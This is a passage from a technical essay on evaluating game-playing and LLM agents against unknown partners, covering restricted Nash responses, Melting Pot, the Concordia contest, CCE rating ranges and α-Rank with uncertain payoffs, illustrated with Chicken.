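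Johanson and colleagues prove that whenever $p$ is above zero, a restricted Nash response is also a safe best response for an $\varepsilon$ equal to its exploitability. If another strategy did better against the model without being more exploitable, it would have scored higher in the formula above. The result is useful because standard equilibrium solvers can compute restricted Nash responses, while finding safe best responses directly is too slow even for games of moderate size.

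The researchers tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. One opponent, A60, was a failed experimental program with large weaknesses. The figures below are winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2,170 | −472 | −701 |
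| Restricted Nash response to the same model | 582 | 7 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 | 0 |

The last row includes the near-equilibrium program's match against itself, which produced its worst result. The restricted response wins about six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program does, but 44 less per hand from the others. On these figures, the restricted response is the better choice if the chance of facing A60 is above about 8 per cent and the opponent is otherwise equally likely to be any of the seven. The unrestricted best response is better still only when that chance exceeds about 23 per cent.

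Models can also help against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues built a player that learned during a match which of four restricted responses to use. Against two competition programs not used in its design, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A similar player that used unrestricted best responses did poorly.

### When to use a worst-case score

A worst-case score is most useful when opponents gain from the agent's losses, can study how it plays, and can repeat an attack that works, as when a poker program plays strangers for money. The program's owner can't assume a weakness is too obscure to matter, since people had used KataGo for years before researchers found the ring attack, which others then learned to copy. An evaluator should report the score as the largest weakness found so far, along with how much computing the search used and what access the attacker had.

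Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games has much less reason to care about the ring attack, because their opponents aren't trying to fool the program. A program that shares a road or a Hanabi game with others needs to be tested with unfamiliar partners instead. A perfectly cautious driver in Chicken always swerves, so she never does worse than −1, but she also gives way to every driver who would have given way to her.

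## What should an evaluation report when the other agents are unknown?

An evaluator often can't know which agents a program will meet once it is in use, so a single rating covers only one of the possibilities. A fuller report shows how the rating changes with the other agents, the equilibrium and errors in the payoff table.

### Partners kept out of training

Researchers normally test an image classifier on pictures it didn't see in training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, apply the same idea to partners. Each of their tests, called a scenario, combines a game with a group of programs called the background population. Agents can practise the game with one another without limit, but they first play with the background population in the test, when they can't train any further.

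The researchers give the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority or the majority of cars on the road. In visitor mode, the background population outnumbers the tested agents, which often have to fit in with its habits. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar ones. Another mode fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if every agent behaved that way.

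The suite has 21 games and about 85 scenarios. One game is an eight-player version of Chicken in which players collect tokens for "hawk" (going straight) or "dove" (swerving) before they meet. The researchers tried three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version and one where all players share their rewards during training. The table gives the tested agents' average score.

| Training method | With training partners | One agent among seven doves | Five agents with three hawks |
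|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO | 12.5 | 76.7 | 8.4 |
| A3C | 15.6 | 70.2 | 11.9 |
| OPRE | 14.8 | 72.4 | 10.9 |
| V-MPO, shared rewards | 22.3 | 33.7 | 10.8 |
| A3C, shared rewards | 23.8 | 26.4 | 11.1 |
| OPRE, shared rewards | 24.7 | 21.2 | 11.2 |

V-MPO ranks first when the other agents are doves and last in the other two columns. OPRE with shared rewards ranks first with its training partners but last with the doves, where the best policy is to play hawk.

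To rank agents overall, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each mix of partners. On these raw scores, V-MPO beats A3C if the scenario with doves gets more than 35 per cent of the weight and the scenario with hawks gets the rest. But Leibo and colleagues rescale each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. V-MPO then beats A3C only if the scenario with doves gets more than about 80 per cent of the weight, because its lead in that scenario is small compared with the spread of scores.

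The researchers also measure what the background population earns. In Chicken, it earned far more when it met agents trained with shared rewards, although the earnings were slightly less equal. A regulator should consider the population's earnings, even though a company choosing an agent for itself might ignore them.

### Who chooses the partners?

In Melting Pot, the designers decide how a partner should behave, reward a program for behaving that way, and check that it does. This lets them test for abilities they don't know how to train. In one game, two agents have to guard separate entrances to a room and harvest its apples without using them up. The designers knew it was hard to train agents to trust each other like this, so they penalized their programs for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each program then guarded one entrance and left the other half of the apples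 alone, as a trustworthy partner would. However, designers can only include behaviour they have thought of.

Contests let evaluators test agents with partners from other developers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in late 2024. Twenty-five teams built agents on the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B, for five kinds of encounter, including haggling and organizing a strike. The organizers tested the agents in 14 scenarios they had kept secret. The partners were the contest's best-scoring entries and programs the organizers had written.

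The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' "rational agent" baseline. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the published practice scenarios, so testing on those alone would have overstated the agents' performance. The model was small and is now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

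The same three agents ranked highest under Elo and three voting methods, so the top places don't depend much on how the evaluator combines the results. But all four methods used results from the same contest, so the agreement doesn't show that these agents would also lead with different partners. The entries that served as partners qualified by doing well with the organizers' programs, and they all used the same language model, which probably made them more alike than agents from competing companies would be. The organizers also designed most of the scenarios so that agents would benefit from cooperating, and a ranking based on them may not hold with partners that try to exploit others.

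*MINDGAMES*, the competition in which opponents' errors decided many games, now offers a fixed pool of partners drawn from highly ranked small-model entries that made few errors. Anyone can run a new agent through the same schedule of games against them, so scores from different dates are comparable. But developers can train against a public pool, and then its members are no longer unfamiliar. A new agent also rarely meets the confused opponents that were common in the competition.

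### The lowest and highest rating

Testing with more partners can still produce a payoff table with many equilibria. An evaluator can report the lowest and highest rating each strategy gets across all coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs), instead of choosing one equilibrium.

At a CCE, no regret rating is positive. Marris and colleagues point out that these conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint distribution. The only other conditions are that the probabilities add up to 1 and that none is negative. Finding the lowest or highest regret rating over all CCEs is therefore a linear programme, as is each round of the deviation ratings. The evaluator solves two programmes for each strategy, one for its lowest rating and one for its highest.

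In Chicken, with the same symbols as for the deviation ratings ($w_1$ if only the first driver swerves, $w_2$ if only the second does, $b$ if both do and $c$ for a crash), the conditions for a CCE are

$$w_1 \ge 11c,\quad w_2 \ge 11c,\quad b \le 11w_1,\quad b \le 11w_2$$

The first driver's regret rating then ranges from −1 to 0 for swerving and from −11 to 0 for going straight.

Two programs' rating ranges can overlap even when one program rates higher at every equilibrium. An earlier section described a program that always goes straight and also pays a fine of 1 for speeding. Its regret rating ranges from −12 to −1, which overlaps with the range for going straight legally, but its rating is 1 lower than the legal program's at every equilibrium. To find out whether the order can change, the evaluator should calculate the range of the difference between the two ratings, which can also be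 done by linear programming. The rating for going straight minus the rating for swerving ranges from −11 to +1, so the order of those two can change.

Payoff ratings need an extra step because, at a CCE, each is an average over only the cases in which the equilibrium assigns the strategy, which makes it a ratio. The CCE conditions still hold if the evaluator multiplies all the probabilities by the same positive number, so the evaluator can scale them until the strategy's own total is 1 and drop the requirement that the whole table add up to 1. This makes the problem linear again. In Chicken, the payoff rating ranges from −1 to −1/12 for swerving and from −1/12 to +1 for going straight. Going straight never ranks lower because its payoff rating counts only the times when a driver goes straight as part of the joint plan. Someone who doesn't know the plan should look at the regret ratings.

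Liu and colleagues' king-of-the-hill game has 500 prompts and 17 models, which gives 144,500 combinations and 534 regret conditions. Covering the king's 17 models would take 34 linear programmes of that size, which is a lot of computing but feasible. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players, so the method doesn't suit games with many players.

Nash equilibria are harder because the players must also choose independently. Each combination's probability is then a product of the players' separate probabilities, and a linear programme can't contain products of unknowns. With two players, the conditions become linear once the evaluator fixes which strategies each player uses with positive probability, but with 17 strategies each there are about 17 billion ways to fix them. With three players, products of unknowns remain even after the evaluator fixes these strategies.

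Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, so the range of regret ratings over CCEs always contains the range over Nash equilibria. The Nash equilibria that the evaluator finds give a range that lies within the full Nash range. In Chicken, the two pure equilibria reach both ends of the CCE range, so the CCE and Nash ranges are the same. In other games, the CCE range may be wider than the Nash range.

### When the payoffs are uncertain

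These calculations treat the payoff table as exact. When it comes from a limited number of games, Rowland and colleagues suggest choosing which games to run next according to what is still unclear. They do this for α-Rank, which ranks strategies by how long evolving populations spend on them. With very strong selection, α-Rank needs to know only which of two strategies earns more in each situation, not by how much. Their method works as follows:

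1. List all pairs of combinations that differ in one player's strategy.
2. Run a game from one of the unsettled pairs and update the confidence intervals for its payoffs.
3. Cross a pair off the list once its two intervals no longer overlap.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

The evaluator can choose intervals that make all the comparisons correct with any desired probability, such as 95 per cent, without knowing in advance how large the payoff differences are. But the method may never finish if two payoffs are exactly equal, and it takes a long time if they are close. In Chicken, going straight is better than swerving by 1 when the other driver swerves, while swerving is better by 11 when the other driver goes straight. If the results are equally noisy, the first comparison needs roughly 121 times as many games as the second.

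The researchers tried this on ten agents that play simulated football, which requires 900 comparisons. The stricter versions used the whole budget of 100,000 games. Requiring more confidence could even lead to more mistakes, because the method used most of its budget on a few comparisons and very little on the rest. In smaller, randomly generated games, a version with looser intervals needed only about a tenth as many games and still made few errors.

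If the budget runs out, the evaluator can report a range for each α-Rank score. Where two payoff intervals still overlap, either strategy could be better, so the populations could move in either direction. Rowland and colleagues show how to find the directions that give a combination its highest or lowest score. The score is the share of time that the populations spend at the combination, which equals 1 divided by the average time they take to return to it. The search is therefore for the directions that make the return time shortest or longest, and standard methods for shortest-path problems can find them.

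One unsettled comparison can change a strategy's score substantially. Suppose the evaluator doesn't yet know whether the first driver does better by going straight than by swerving when the second swerves. If she does, the populations spend half their time with her going straight, so going straight scores 1/2. If she doesn't, they always end up with her swerving and him going straight, so her score for going straight is 0.

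Running more games won't help if the payoffs really differ between opponents. In *α-Rank-Collections*, Pieroth and Bichler (2022) start with a probability for each possible set of payoffs, run α-Rank on each resulting game, and average the scores. In their version of Chicken, each player has probability $p$ of being a type that prefers a fight to backing down. If both players are this type, they fight. If only one is, the other backs down. If neither is, one of them backs down, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. The average score is $p^2$ for a fight and $(1-p^2)/2$ for each of the two outcomes where one player backs down. Those two outcomes together still get almost 4 per cent when $p$ is 98 per cent.

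The method treats each possible game as if the players had learned to play that game. Players who are themselves unsure whom they face may act differently. In the earlier example, one in ten second drivers had an armoured car, and the first driver couldn't tell which, so she always swerved. If we average the α-Rank scores over the two kinds of car, she swerves only 55 per cent of the time. An evaluator who uses the average should say who is supposed to be uncertain and also publish the separate results, since the average doesn't show which outcome goes with which opponent.

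Running α-Rank repeatedly can be slow. For a game with five players and six strategies each, Pieroth and Bichler needed more than six minutes for one set of payoffs, so 1,000 sets would take over four days on one machine. Other researchers have reduced some of this work. Yang et al. (2020) found a way to approximate α-Rank without building the full payoff table, and Du et al. (2021) and Rashid et al. (2021) proposed methods for getting the correct ranking from fewer games.

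### A report on Chicken

Suppose an evaluator has run enough games to settle every payoff except that of a crash. The estimate for a crash is −12, with a confidence interval from −14 to −10. The report could start with what the first driver earns:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | +1 | −12 (−14 to −10) |

It would then give her regret ratings at each Nash equilibrium and their range over all CCEs, using the central estimate of −12:

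| | Swerve | Go straight | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes straight, he swerves | −1 | 0 | None |
| She swerves, he goes straight | 0 | −11 | None |
| Both swerve 11/12 of the time | 0 | 0 | 1 game in 144 |
| Range over all CCEs | −1 to 0 | −11 to 0 | Up to 1 game in 23 |

With the crash payoff anywhere in its interval, the −11 could be as low as −13 or as high as −9.

The most useful part for someone choosing a program is probably the last table, which doesn't assume an equilibrium at all:

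| Chance that the other driver swerves | Payoff: swerve | Payoff: go straight | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −12 | Swerve |
| 50% | −0.5 | −5.5 | Swerve |
| 80% | −0.2 | −1.6 | Swerve |
| 90% | −0.1 | −0.3 | Swerve |
| 91.7% | −0.08 | −0.08 | Either |
| 95% | −0.05 | +0.35 | Go straight |
| 100% | 0 | +1 | Go straight |

Because of the uncertainty about crashes, the switch could come anywhere between 90 and 92.9 per cent.

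A plain average would have been −0.5 for swerving and −5.5 for going straight, as in the 50 per cent row. Swerving looks much better on those figures. They don't show that going straight does better against drivers who nearly always swerve, or that by going straight instead of swerving she can gain at most 1 but can lose 11.

The last table also shows what to measure next. If other drivers swerved in 95 of 100 recorded games, a 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 89 to 98 per cent, which is too wide to settle whether going straight is the better choice. If they swerved in 950 of 1,000, the interval is about 93 to 96 per cent, and going straight is better even if the loss from a crash is 14.

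All this applies to drivers whose choice doesn't depend on hers. Drivers who retaliate have no fixed chance of swerving, so the table's rows should instead be kinds of opponent, such as one that always swerves and one that retaliates, and its columns should be whole programs.

### What the extra detail costs

Every new partner has to play every agent, including those already tested if their scores are to remain comparable. Good reference points also take a lot of compute. To estimate the best possible score in each Melting Pot scenario, Leibo and colleagues trained a separate agent on that scenario for up to a billion steps. Even so, in a Chicken scenario with a mixture of hawks and doves, this agent scored 15.2, lower than the 15.6 of an ordinary A3C agent.

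When a leaderboard changes its pool of partner agents to keep them unfamiliar, new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. An operator could publish one pool for practice, keep another private, and retest a few old agents whenever the private pool changes. The retests would show how much of a change in scores comes from the new partners.

A range can also be too wide to support a decision. In Chicken, the CCE range runs from going straight being 11 worse than swerving to it being 1 better. The evaluator can narrow the range by adding evidence about the opponents to the linear programme as another constraint. If the evaluator counts only equilibria in which the other driver swerves at least 95 per cent of the time, going straight is better by between 0.4 and 1. If the evidence supports a minimum of only 80 per cent, the difference runs from −1.4 to +1, and the evaluator shouldn't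 rank the two without a further assumption.

There is still a good case for a headline rating. Someone buying a program has to pick one, and software that selects agents during training needs a number to compare. If a report contains only ranges, readers will summarize them in different ways, and developers will quote the end that favors their program. A rating that uses the same partners and weights every year also lets readers track progress.

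An evaluation should report its headline result with the main assumption behind it and the point at which the ranking would change. For Chicken, two sentences would be enough: "Swerving scores 5 points more than going straight if other drivers swerve half the time. Going straight scores more if they swerve over 92 per cent of the time."
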